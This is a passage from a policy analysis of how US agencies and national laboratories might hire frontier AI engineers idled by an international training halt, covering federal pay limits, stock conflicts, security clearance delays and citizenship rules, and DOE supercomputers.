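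The packages that made headlines were much larger. Calcalist reported that in August 2025 OpenAI gave its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, worth several million dollars for some employees. Two months earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers went to a few people at the height of a boom and are a poor guide to what most of the idled engineers would be giving up.

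### The standard offer

Each grade of the General Schedule has ten steps, and employees get a supplement that depends on where they work. In Washington it is 33.94 percent, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. Applying it to the base rates in the Federal Register's *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025) gives the likely range of her offer:

| Grade and step | Base pay | Pay in Washington |
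|---|---|---|
| GS-14, step 1 | $107,446 | $143,913 |
| GS-14, step 10 | $139,684 | $187,093 |
| GS-15, step 1 | $126,384 | $169,279 |
| GS-15, step 5 | $143,236 | $191,850 |
| GS-15, step 10 | $164,301 | $197,200 |

The last figure would be $220,065, but the law caps it at $197,200, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is the pay scale for senior political appointees. GS-15 employees in Washington reach the cap at step 6. Those in Dallas, where the supplement is smaller, reach it at step 8, as NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* shows.

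War Force advertised salaries of $125,776 to $197,200, according to MeriTalk. The top of that range is the pay ceiling, and the bottom is GS-14 step 1 with a supplement of 17.06 percent. Few recruits could reach the top, because on the ordinary scale even a GS-14 employee at step 10 would need a supplement of more than 41 percent, well above Washington's.

The engineer's best standard offer is therefore $197,200, about a ninth of what she makes now. Even leaving her stock aside, her salary would fall by more than 40 percent.

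A signing bonus would not change this much. Agencies paid 7,243 recruitment incentives in fiscal 2016, according to Federal Times' *Agencies rarely use special pay authorities, GAO finds* (2017), so such bonuses are fairly routine. But another legal limit generally caps a federal employee's combined salary and bonuses at $253,100 a year, and the agency has to defer anything above that.

### Ways around the ceiling

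Congress has created several special pay authorities, laws that let agencies pay certain specialists outside the General Schedule. Most limit the number of posts.

| Route | Highest basic pay in 2026 | Posts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical position pay | $253,100, or more if OPM's director approves | 800 across the government |
| DARPA and four other defense offices | $438,450 | 250 |
| Pentagon "highly qualified experts" | $228,000 plus locality pay | 2,500 |
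| National Security Agency cyber staff | $292,300 | about 100 |
| Homeland Security's cyber talent system | $379,650 | no fixed number |

Any agency can request critical position pay for a job that needs an extremely high level of expertise. OPM decides after consulting the White House budget office. Until August 2026, an agency had to show "exceptional circumstances" to pay more than $228,000, and regulations required the President's written approval for anything above $253,100. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) dropped the "exceptional circumstances" test and gave the President's approval power to OPM's director.

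Agencies have hardly used this authority. In 2025 OPM had authorized it for 65 posts, but agencies were using it for only 25 people. Federal Times reported figures of 7, 7 and 34 for fiscal years 2014 to 2016. A former chairman of the Federal Salary Council wrote in Government Executive (2026) that it had never covered more than a dozen posts. The official counts have exceeded a dozen, but they are still low enough to support his point.

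The new rules should increase its use, though perhaps not for engineers. In May 2026 President Trump approved up to 400 of the 800 posts for staff on national security investment programs, at salaries of up to $400,000. Those 400 and the 65 existing authorizations leave 335 posts for every other specialty in the government.

An engineer who received critical pay would get no locality pay on top of it. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, told agencies that they can later reduce or end critical pay, and that an employee who had fair warning cannot appeal. To pay her more than $253,100, the agency would also have to submit market pay data, evidence that it had trouble recruiting, and her qualifications. An agency could do this for a few stars, but doing it for hundreds of people would be slow. Justifying the higher pay might also get harder during a halt,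 because the market data would show AI salaries falling.

The Pentagon can offer more through DARPA, its agency for speculative research. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science* lets DARPA hire up to 140 outside experts and pay them up to 150 percent of the Vice President's compensation. At the Vice President's official rate of $292,300, that is $438,450. The real maximum may be lower because Congress had frozen the Vice President's actual pay at least through January 2026, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*.

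Four other defense offices have the same pay limit: the Defense Innovation Unit (35 posts), the Space Development Agency (25), the Strategic Capabilities Office (20) and the Office of Strategic Capital (30, for finance experts). That leaves 220 posts for people with technical skills. Terms last up to four years, and most of the offices can extend them by two. The military's laboratories get 40 more posts, at lower pay. Congress also gave the Pentagon's AI office five posts, but that authority expired at the end of 2024.

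Many of the 220 posts are presumably already filled. DARPA hires outsiders mostly as program managers, who choose and fund research that universities and companies carry out. The job is prestigious, but someone who likes debugging training runs might not enjoy it.

To hire larger numbers, the Pentagon would have to use its authority to appoint "highly qualified experts." The U.S. Code's *Attracting highly qualified experts* allows up to 2,500 of them, each paid no more than the top of the government's senior-level scale plus locality pay. In principle, that is enough posts for more than half of the roughly 4,000 frontier staff at American companies, but the Pentagon also needs experts in many other fields and would have to fund each salary.

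Intelligence agencies can pay higher rates for science and engineering jobs, but the law generally caps those rates at the same $197,200. As an exception, the National Security Agency can pay about 100 people as much as the Vice President's official salary if its director certifies them by name as critical to its cyber mission. A pretraining researcher would have to count as cyber staff to qualify. The number of people the agency pays at that rate is not public.

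Homeland Security faces a similar restriction. Its Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which opened in November 2021, can pay 150 percent of level I of the Executive Schedule in exceptional cases. The department planned to fill 150 posts through it in 2022, but hiring started slowly. Many cluster engineers and security specialists at AI companies could probably qualify, but it would be harder for researchers who improve training methods.

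So agencies can offer good pay to a few hundred people but not to thousands. This is awkward for arms control because the Pentagon's 220 high-paid technical posts outnumber the people Luan would trust to lead a frontier run, and those are the people whose hiring would most alarm the other parties to a halt.

### Her shares in the company

The engineer also owns OpenAI stock, and a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. She could get a waiver, recuse herself from those matters or sell the stock. The exemption for small holdings covers only about $15,000 of stock in a listed company.

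If she sold shares that had gained $2 million, she would normally owe $476,000 in tax at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax if she puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. She must get the certificate before selling the shares, and she will owe the postponed tax when she sells the new investments. The certificate does not postpone income tax on stock she receives as pay.

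Finding a buyer may be difficult too. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI was still private in February 2026, and Fortune described the company's plans to list on the stock market later that year.

Stock she has not yet received is a separate problem. Technology companies often award restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in installments (or "vest") as long as the employee stays. She normally loses the unvested shares if she resigns, but if she takes leave and keeps them, she risks breaking section 209, which bars outside pay for government work.

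The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) explains why managers on loan to Tech Force can keep such stock. The department's lawyers considered an employee on a year's unpaid leave from a large, listed company. The company had awarded her stock units before anyone discussed government service, and they vest every quarter as long as she remains an employee, whatever she does. The lawyers concluded that the stock rewards her earlier work for the company, so she can keep receiving it.

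Suppose the engineer goes to Washington on these terms as a GS-14 at step 10, in a year when $1.5 million of her stock is due to vest. She would receive $187,093 from the government and the $1.5 million from OpenAI, which together come to about 91 percent of her present pay. If she resigned from OpenAI to take the same job, she would get about 10 percent.

It is unclear whether she would qualify. The lawyers did not consider stock units at start-ups, where policies vary more, and they assumed that OPM would keep recruits out of matters affecting their companies. They also expected recruits to work on separate technology projects and not make policy. She would have no guarantee of new stock while on leave, so spending several years on loan to the government would cost her more each year as her old awards ran out.

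Recusal could be especially hard for AI staff. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, said that someone with AI stock who advises on AI "would have been a no-go" in his day. Cynthia Brown, of a watchdog group, asked whether such employees would serve the public or steer government decisions in favor of their own companies.

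A halt would make this conflict worse. The engineer might be an excellent choice to help inspectors judge whether a data center is hiding a training run. But the value of any OpenAI stock she still owned might depend on how long the halt lasted and how strictly governments enforced it, so she would probably have to sell it before doing that work.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from frontier laboratories without matching their pay. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, mainly to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and renamed it in 2025. Its job adverts that year offered research scientists total packages from about £65,000 to £145,000. The top package combined a base salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230.

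At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is $188,500, slightly below the US ceiling. Yet the institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It hired these people during the boom, when they had excellent alternatives.

The institute is decent evidence that an agency can hire good people with a pay ceiling near $200,000, but much weaker evidence about how many would come. Only some of its staff came from frontier companies, and others came from universities, where £145,000 is a very good salary. The work also appeals to people who worry about AI risk, because they get to test models, sometimes before release. An engineer who spent five years trying to make models more capable may not share that motive, and a Pentagon job connecting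 software to maintenance records would not satisfy it anyway.

### Would pay decide it?

The gap between $1.85 million and $197,200 looks hopeless, but a halt would change the first number. Some illustrative cases show by how much:

| Her best private option | Yearly pay | Multiple of the federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Present job, average stock | $1,850,000 | 9.4 |
| Present job, stock worth 80 percent less | $650,000 | 3.3 |
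| New job at her old salary, without stock | $350,000 | 1.8 |

Investors value AI companies partly on the expectation of better models, and the companies outbid each other for staff who can build them. A halt would end much of that bidding. Several thousand people with similar skills would be looking for work at once, so even the last row could be optimistic. In that case, a defense post at $438,450 would be her best offer.

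Stock prices might hold up better than the table suggests. A company with popular models could become more profitable, because it would no longer have to pay for the next giant training run or fear that a rival's would make its products obsolete. Its employees would then have good reason to stay until their stock vested. Agencies might find recruiting hardest in the first year or two, when people still had unvested stock and some hoped the halt would collapse.

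Wealth also affects the decision. Sherwood News, writing about OpenAI's stock pay in 2024, asked why employees who were already rich, and could easily raise money for a start-up, would stay at a company whose mission had changed. Those employees could afford to work for a government salary. Altman takes about $76,000 a year and has no equity, according to Fortune. But an engineer with several million dollars in savings doesn't need a government job. She could retire, or spend two years on a start-up unrelated to frontier training.

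For someone in that position, the work probably matters more than the difference between $197,200 and $250,000. One expert convened by Hague and colleagues argued that the government can sometimes offer more fulfilling work than other employers, and several of the experts had noticed that nearly everyone in some technology fellowships extended their stay. But they were discussing AI staff in general, few of whom would have been giving up seven-figure pay.

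The same group pointed out that starting people near the top of the scale narrows the pay gap on the first day but may leave them no room to move up. If the engineer starts at the top of GS-15, her pay can rise only when the ceiling does, and those increases may not keep up with inflation. Base pay rose 1 percent in 2026, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*.

Pay is therefore a serious obstacle to hiring frontier staff today, but would probably be a smaller one during a long halt. It would still matter to people with young families or large San Francisco mortgages, and to anyone who joined an AI company too recently to have become rich. These people may be the most likely to need a job, and agencies would mostly offer them the standard pay scale. The national laboratories might offer somewhat more, because their contractors set their own salaries.

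If a government only wants to keep the engineer from working for a foreign state or company that would break the halt, it has to offer enough for her to turn that recruiter down, whether or not the offer matches her old pay. The recruiter would not be bound by the General Schedule, and might pay her many times her old salary for the few skills that the halt had made useless everywhere else.

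## Security clearances and citizenship

A foreign recruiter could also put the engineer to work within weeks. The Pentagon might need most of a year, because much of the defense work that would interest her is classified and requires a security clearance. She is a US citizen, but perhaps a third of idled frontier staff are not, and almost none of them could get a clearance.

### From sponsorship to decision

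An engineer can't apply for a clearance on her own; an agency or contractor has to sponsor her for a job that requires one. A contractor first needs a clearance for the company itself, which an agency or an already cleared contractor must request for a specific contract, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The company then has 20 days to submit its ownership records and disclose its foreign interests, and officials also look at its parent companies and private equity backers. This process could be slow for an AI company with many foreign investors.

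Next she fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire, listing ten years of addresses and jobs, seven years of foreign travel and close foreign contacts, and any debts, arrests or drug use. Mistakes can delay her case. In the spring of 2026, investigators across the government sent back 2.9 percent of cases, often over missing fingerprints or incomplete paperwork, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix. These figures are from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting.

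Investigators then check what she wrote. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work across the government. It searches criminal and credit records and, for a Top Secret clearance, usually interviews her and people who know her, such as neighbors and former colleagues.

An adjudicator, who is a different official from the investigator, reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. Adjudicators use 13 published guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money and drugs, and they are supposed to consider the whole person. One bad answer doesn't necessarily lead to a denial, and an applicant who is denied can appeal.

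Many intelligence jobs require both a Top Secret clearance and access to "sensitive compartmented information," which is material about intelligence sources and methods that agencies divide into separately controlled compartments. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* lists a polygraph test and a psychological or medical exam as further steps at some agencies. Polygraph examiners may ask about crime, drugs, espionage and lies on the clearance form.

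### How long it takes

The government publishes several sets of figures that measure different things, which makes them easy to misread.

| Who | Period | Level | Days | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | mid-2026 | Top Secret | 243 | mean of all cases |
| Defense contractors | mid-2026 | Secret | 197 | mean of all cases |
| Defense contractors | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | Top Secret | 227 | mean of fastest 90% |
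| Defense contractors | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | Secret | 156 | mean of fastest 90% |
| Whole government | Jan.–Mar. 2026 | High-risk posts, including Top Secret | about 148 | mean of fastest 90% |
| Whole government | Jan.–Mar. 2026 | Moderate-risk posts, including Secret | about 85 | mean of fastest 90% |

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported the mid-2026 contractor figures from a DCSA presentation. The earlier contractor figures are from its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and the government-wide figures are from the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA switched from measuring the fastest 90 percent of cases to measuring all cases between the two contractor reports, so the rise from 227 to 243 days doesn't show that the process got slower.

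Contractors seem to wait much longer than everyone else. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that the government-wide averages include so many military recruits that they are a poor guide to an engineer's wait. None of these figures is a median, and a few very long cases pull up a mean, so a typical applicant with a simple history probably waits less than 243 days. An applicant with family in Shanghai probably waits longer.

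GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) warned of significant reliability problems in these data. GAO had also found that the government was missing its targets for nearly every phase, and that the average time for initial Top Secret cases rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The government-wide figure for high-risk posts fell sharply in early 2026, from 205 days the quarter before, but the target is 75 days.

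Most of the contractors' wait comes after the investigation. For a Top Secret clearance, the 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. Software that automatically approves the simplest cases helps some agencies, but it would do little for an applicant whose case requires judgment.

The backlog is growing again. One Performance Accountability Council chart puts DCSA's pending investigations at 121,000 in the spring of 2026, up from 101,000 a quarter earlier. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives over 152,000 for the same quarter, up from 98,000 in January, and doesn't reconcile the two. On either count, 4,000 AI engineers would add only about 3 percent to the backlog, so officials could move them all to the front of the line without delaying anyone else much.

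Intelligence jobs take longest. The agencies' own recruitment site gives an average of 9 to 12 months for their whole process.

### Who can't get one, and who waits longer

Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance, so a green card isn't enough. An agency can give a noncitizen with rare expertise limited access for a specific project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's own country, and only if investigators can check the person's background for the previous ten years. This limited access might be useful to a British pretraining researcher, but it wouldn't be to a Chinese one.

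Many of the defense job advertisements include the same limit as War Force's, though the Pentagon has a visa route for some foreigners on joint research projects with other governments. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that the department has 100 of these visas and uses only about 30 percent of them. The think tank wants the department to use the rest and to start a "Project Paperclip 2.0" that recruits researchers from Chinese AI labs. Recruiting those researchers during a halt would look to China like preparation for cheating.

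Citizens with a second nationality are eligible. The guidelines treat dual citizenship as a problem only when it comes with signs of divided loyalty, such as working for the other government or hiding a foreign passport. Foreign relatives matter more, and adjudicators consider which country they live in, how close they are to the applicant, and whether that country's government could pressure them. Property, a business or large investments abroad raise the same concern. An engineer with parents in Toronto faces much less scrutiny than one with parents in Beijing, even if both engineers have been Americans for 20 years.

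Federal law bars people who currently use illegal drugs from holding a security clearance. Past use is often forgivable, depending on how recent and frequent it was and whether the applicant can show convincingly that they have stopped. Lying about it on the form is usually a bigger problem than the drug use itself, and can be a crime.

A naturalized engineer may have more foreign ties for an adjudicator to weigh, and investigators will find it harder to verify the years she spent abroad. LawAI gives foreign business ties as an example of a complication that requires more investigation.

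### How many of 1,000 would be eligible?

No AI company publishes the citizenship of its staff, so any estimate has to start from other groups.

*Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) studied 1,757 people with AI doctorates from top American universities. Over half were immigrants, judging by where they had taken their first degrees, and the immigrants were more likely than the Americans to join top AI companies. Among everyone in the American workforce with a doctorate who worked in computing or mathematics in 2021, the immigrant share was 58 percent, according to Axios' *Foreign-born STEM talent remains key to U.S. research* (2024). The best-known example is more extreme, but it involves a handful of star recruits and is weak evidence about thousands of engineers. When Meta named the first 11 researchers for its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025,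 all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, as *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported.

Many foreign-born workers are U.S. citizens, however. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) found that 42 percent of foreign-born science and technology workers were noncitizens in 2023, but that category includes nurses and carpenters. India and China supply many of the AI researchers, and NCSES's *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026) shows that 59 percent of STEM workers born in India and 48 percent of those born in China were not citizens, or 56 percent of the two groups combined.

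The middle case below rests on these assumptions:

1. Of 1,000 idled engineers at American companies, 58 percent were born abroad. This borrows the rate for people with doctorates, which many engineers don't have.
2. Of those born abroad, 56 percent are not citizens. This borrows the rate for Indian- and Chinese-born workers in all technical jobs.
3. Every citizen applies, and no noncitizen gets limited access.
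4. The government clears 95 percent of the US-born applicants within a year, and 80 percent of the foreign-born citizens. These two numbers are guesses.

The other cases change the first two assumptions and keep the third and fourth. The favorable case assumes that 50 percent were born abroad and that 42 percent of those are noncitizens. The unfavorable case uses 70 percent for both, which is also a guess, based on the theory that frontier staff are young and many arrived recently.

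| Case | Born abroad | Noncitizens | Citizens | Cleared within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 500 | 210 | 790 | about 710 |
| Middle | 580 | 325 | 675 | about 600 |
| Unfavorable | 700 | 490 | 510 | about 450 |

Some evidence supports the favorable case. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that most of the researchers in their data had stayed, and people who stay for a long time can become citizens. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, make up only 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce. But that workforce is much larger than the frontier companies', and the estimate leaves out noncitizens with green cards or other visas.

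In the middle case, about 2,400 of the roughly 4,000 frontier staff at American companies could be cleared and at work within a year of applying. At Tech Force's pace of about 540 recruits a year, placing them would take more than four years. Citizenship rules would therefore exclude many people but would not be the main limit on how many the agencies could take.

The rules make it harder to hire teams than individuals. Luan thinks frontier training depends on people who work closely together. If a third of them are ineligible, as in the middle case, an agency can rarely hire a whole group. A team of ten picked at random would have about a 2 percent chance of being all citizens.

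The engineers whom the agencies can't hire are also the most likely to leave the country. An H-1B worker who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave. AI companies have been recruiting more of these workers. OpenAI had 63 certified applications in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 and Anthropic had 59, up from 20 and 10 a year earlier, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026). Green card holders would have no such deadline, so the number forced out would be well below 325 in 1,000. But if the purpose of hiring idled engineers is to keep them from taking their skills to a country that might break the halt, visa extensions could help more than defense jobs.

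### Ways to shorten the wait

The obvious remedy is an interim clearance, which officials can grant if the form and the quickest checks turn up nothing worrying. LawAI thinks agencies use interim clearances unevenly, possibly because they overestimate the chance of a final denial. It suggests that leaders promise to back the staff who grant them. Applicants with complicated foreign ties would benefit most from an interim clearance but are presumably the least likely to get one.

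People given temporary access can also go without full vetting for longer than intended. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim access to Top Secret and compartmented information for new White House staff, for up to six months. One of his aides then worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process, according to an MS NOW report described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The article, by a former CIA official, accepts that a new administration can't leave posts empty for six or seven months, but objects that nobody finished the checks.

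About 80 percent of federal recruits start work before the final decision, on a preliminary determination, a quick check that lets them into the building but not into classified files. The figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council and is uncertain because only about half of agencies had responded. For high-risk posts, the check took about 24 days in the spring of 2026. An engineer could spend the remaining months on unclassified work, such as fixing software or testing commercial models. There is plenty of this work, but she might not be willing to do it while she waits.

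Someone who already has a clearance can move much faster. Within the Pentagon, officials take up to two days to accept a cleared person from another part of the department. This practice, called reciprocity, works less well at the intelligence agencies, which warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process. The government also now monitors cleared people's records continuously, and according to ClearanceJobs, an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract or program even while she is still trusted in her current one.

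AI companies with classified contracts already employ some cleared staff, who would be the quickest to move to an agency. Their number isn't public. They probably include more people who install and support models on secure networks than people who train them.

DCSA also hopes software will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted an official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Contractors were still waiting more than six months for a Secret clearance that summer, so any such speedup had not yet reached them.

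### The Manhattan Project

The United States has hired foreign-born scientists for secret work much faster than this. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, depended on them. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, a year after Italy declared war on the United States. Until that October, the government classed him as an enemy alien. Hans Bethe, born in Germany, and Edward Teller, born in Hungary, became Americans only in 1941, and both were at Los Alamos in 1943.

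J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was born in New York, but the Army's security officers didn't want to clear him. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all been Communists, and he had given money to causes close to the party. In July 1943, when Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, ordered the officers to clear him without delay, whatever information they had, because he was "absolutely essential to the project."

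Groves's project produced a bomb two years later, but it had also admitted a Soviet spy. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain and become a British subject in 1942. He came to the United States with a British team in late 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the following summer. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe and did not investigate him properly. British security officers had known of reports about his politics but decided that his usefulness outweighed the risk. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. Fuchs confessed in 1950. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

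Stricter rules would not necessarily have prevented the spying at Los Alamos. A citizenship rule would have kept out Fuchs, but it would also have kept out Fermi and let in Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York who passed secrets to the Soviets from Los Alamos as a teenager. Security officers objected to Oppenheimer, whom most historians don't consider a spy. A slower, more careful check on Fuchs might well have worked, since evidence of his politics already existed.

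Groves accepted those risks because he thought he was racing Germany. A government that intended to honor a halt on AI training would have no such race to win, so it could let its engineers wait eight months for clearances, but one that secretly meant to keep training would be in much the same position as Groves and could do what he did.

### What the wait would do to absorption

How much eight months matters depends on how long the halt lasts, which nobody can predict. The table compares the average waits with halts of three illustrative lengths, assuming the engineer applies on the first day and gets no interim clearance.

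| Job | Months without classified work | Share of a 1-year halt | Share of a 5-year halt | Share of a 10-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, contractor | 6.5 | 54% | 11% | 5% |
| Top Secret, contractor | 8 | 67% | 13% | 7% |
| Intelligence agency | 9–12 | 75–100% | 15–20% | 8–10% |

The wait for clearances would make defense hiring pointless during a pause of weeks like OpenAI's in 2026, because the company would be training again before the first decisions arrived. The wait would be a minor problem in a halt of five or ten years, but it would matter more to an engineer on a two-year appointment like Tech Force's. If she started right away on a preliminary determination and then waited eight months for a Top Secret clearance, she would spend a third of her term on work that didn't require one.

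Applicants normally keep their old jobs while they wait for a clearance. The people at risk are those whose company lays them off early, especially if they have little savings. An agency would have to pay these engineers from the first month and find them unclassified work.

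## The US national laboratories

An idled engineer could do unclassified work at a national laboratory for years without a clearance. The Department of Energy owns 17 of these laboratories and pays contractors to run all but one. Their staff are outside the General Schedule, have access to some of the world's largest computers and often spend a decade on one project, so the laboratories offer the closest government match for frontier training work. But they could probably take only a few hundred newcomers a year, and the weapons laboratories are where another government would least want to see a former head of pretraining.

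### Who runs them and who sets the pay

Five laboratories matter most here.

| Laboratory | Operator | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Triad National Security (Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California) | Nuclear weapons |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Lawrence Livermore National Security (the University of California, Bechtel and others) | Nuclear weapons |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | A Honeywell subsidiary | Non-nuclear parts of weapons |
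| Argonne, Illinois | UChicago Argonne (the University of Chicago) | Open science |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | UT-Battelle (the University of Tennessee and Battelle) | Mostly open science |

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, oversees the first three. The department's Office of Science oversees Argonne and Oak Ridge. Together the five employ roughly 50,000 people, including administrators, technicians and tradespeople.

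The operator sets salaries, but the department reimburses the operator and approves its yearly plan for raises. Laboratory pay is therefore more flexible than the General Schedule, though politicians can still interfere with it. When President Obama froze federal pay in 2010, his energy secretary froze the contractors' salaries for two years as well.

Federal law also limits how much of one person's pay the government will reimburse. In 2024 the limit was $646,000, more than three times the General Schedule ceiling. A laboratory could legally match the OpenAI engineer's $350,000 salary, though not her stock. It probably wouldn't, because she would earn more than her manager. Experienced machine-learning scientists at the laboratories typically earn between $130,000 and $230,000.

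She would have less trouble over the stock she already owns, because sections 208 and 209, which might force a federal employee to sell shares or give up unvested ones, don't cover a contractor's staff. The laboratories have their own conflict-of-interest rules, though, so she might have to stay out of dealings with OpenAI. Livermore is about 45 miles east of San Francisco, so she might not have to move.

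Argonne and Oak Ridge can hire noncitizens for open research after a security review, which would help some of the frontier staff who can't get a clearance. The weapons laboratories are much stricter. Since 2025, federal law has generally kept Chinese and Russian citizens out of their non-public areas unless the Department of Energy grants a waiver.

Work at the laboratories also lasts longer than a two-year Tech Force term. The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) includes a schedule to 2033 for the department's open-science computers.

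### The Genesis Mission

Most of the laboratories' new AI work is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs it. The department has since started calling AI "Super Intelligence," a name that could be unhelpful if the program ever has to reassure foreign inspectors.

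The Department of Energy had chosen 297 Genesis Mission projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Laboratories lead fewer than a third of them. Of the first 278, universities lead 168, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to Skinner, writing for the innovation group SSTI. An idled engineer could therefore work on a Genesis project without joining a laboratory.

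The Genesis Mission's total funding is less clear. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies, but Skinner says the first 278 projects will share up to $5 billion. Companies and other partners had promised more than $800 million by July, and by November FedScoop put industry's share at $2.5 billion.

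The companies mostly offer computing time and access to their models, which doesn't pay anyone's salary. Microsoft's contribution is typical. Of its $60 million, $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services and the rest is engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the 24 organizations that signed the first collaboration agreements, but these are non-binding, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*.

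Congress has been less generous than Gil hoped. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding." According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he has also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for the mission.

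### The computers

Three of the four fastest machines on the November 2026 Top500 list of supercomputers are at these laboratories: El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The list ranks machines by their speed at the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need for simulations. AI training uses much less precise arithmetic, so the rankings are a poor guide to how well a machine would train a model.

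Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge that month, shows the difference. It ranks only 14th, but it was designed with AI in mind. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that it has just over 4,000 AMD chips and a peak of 20 exaflops (20 billion billion operations a second) at the 8-bit precision that some developers use for training. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, about half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis, and the rest go to AMD under a partnership. A node-hour is one hour on one of its eight-chip servers.

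By those figures, Lux, which people use to forecast river levels, could break the halt with a single training run. At a quarter of its peak speed, the machine would perform 5 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 56 hours. The run would use about 28,000 node-hours, less than 1 percent of the yearly total.

Lux could not match a current frontier run. OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*. A run that occupied 100,000 such chips for three months would take Lux about six years, assuming its chips are roughly as fast.

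The Department of Energy plans to build a supercomputer called Solstice at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle. It is supposed to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, and a smaller system called Equinox is supposed to have 10,000. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* gave 2026 as the delivery date for Equinox. Verdict reported that both systems are designed to train and run large frontier models. If a halt began before Solstice was finished, the government would face an awkward choice about whether to complete it.

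*Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, gives an even higher total for the department's computing power, more than 4 zettaflops at low precision. That is about 100 times the peak of Lux at its lowest precision, so the total almost certainly includes machines that don't exist yet.

### The models they have trained

Laboratory staff have trained language models, but much smaller ones than AI companies have. Argonne's main effort is AuroraGPT, a series of models for scientists. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes an internally funded project with separate teams for data, pretraining, post-training and evaluation, much like a small AI company. The project had models with 7 billion parameters and planned to scale to 70 billion.

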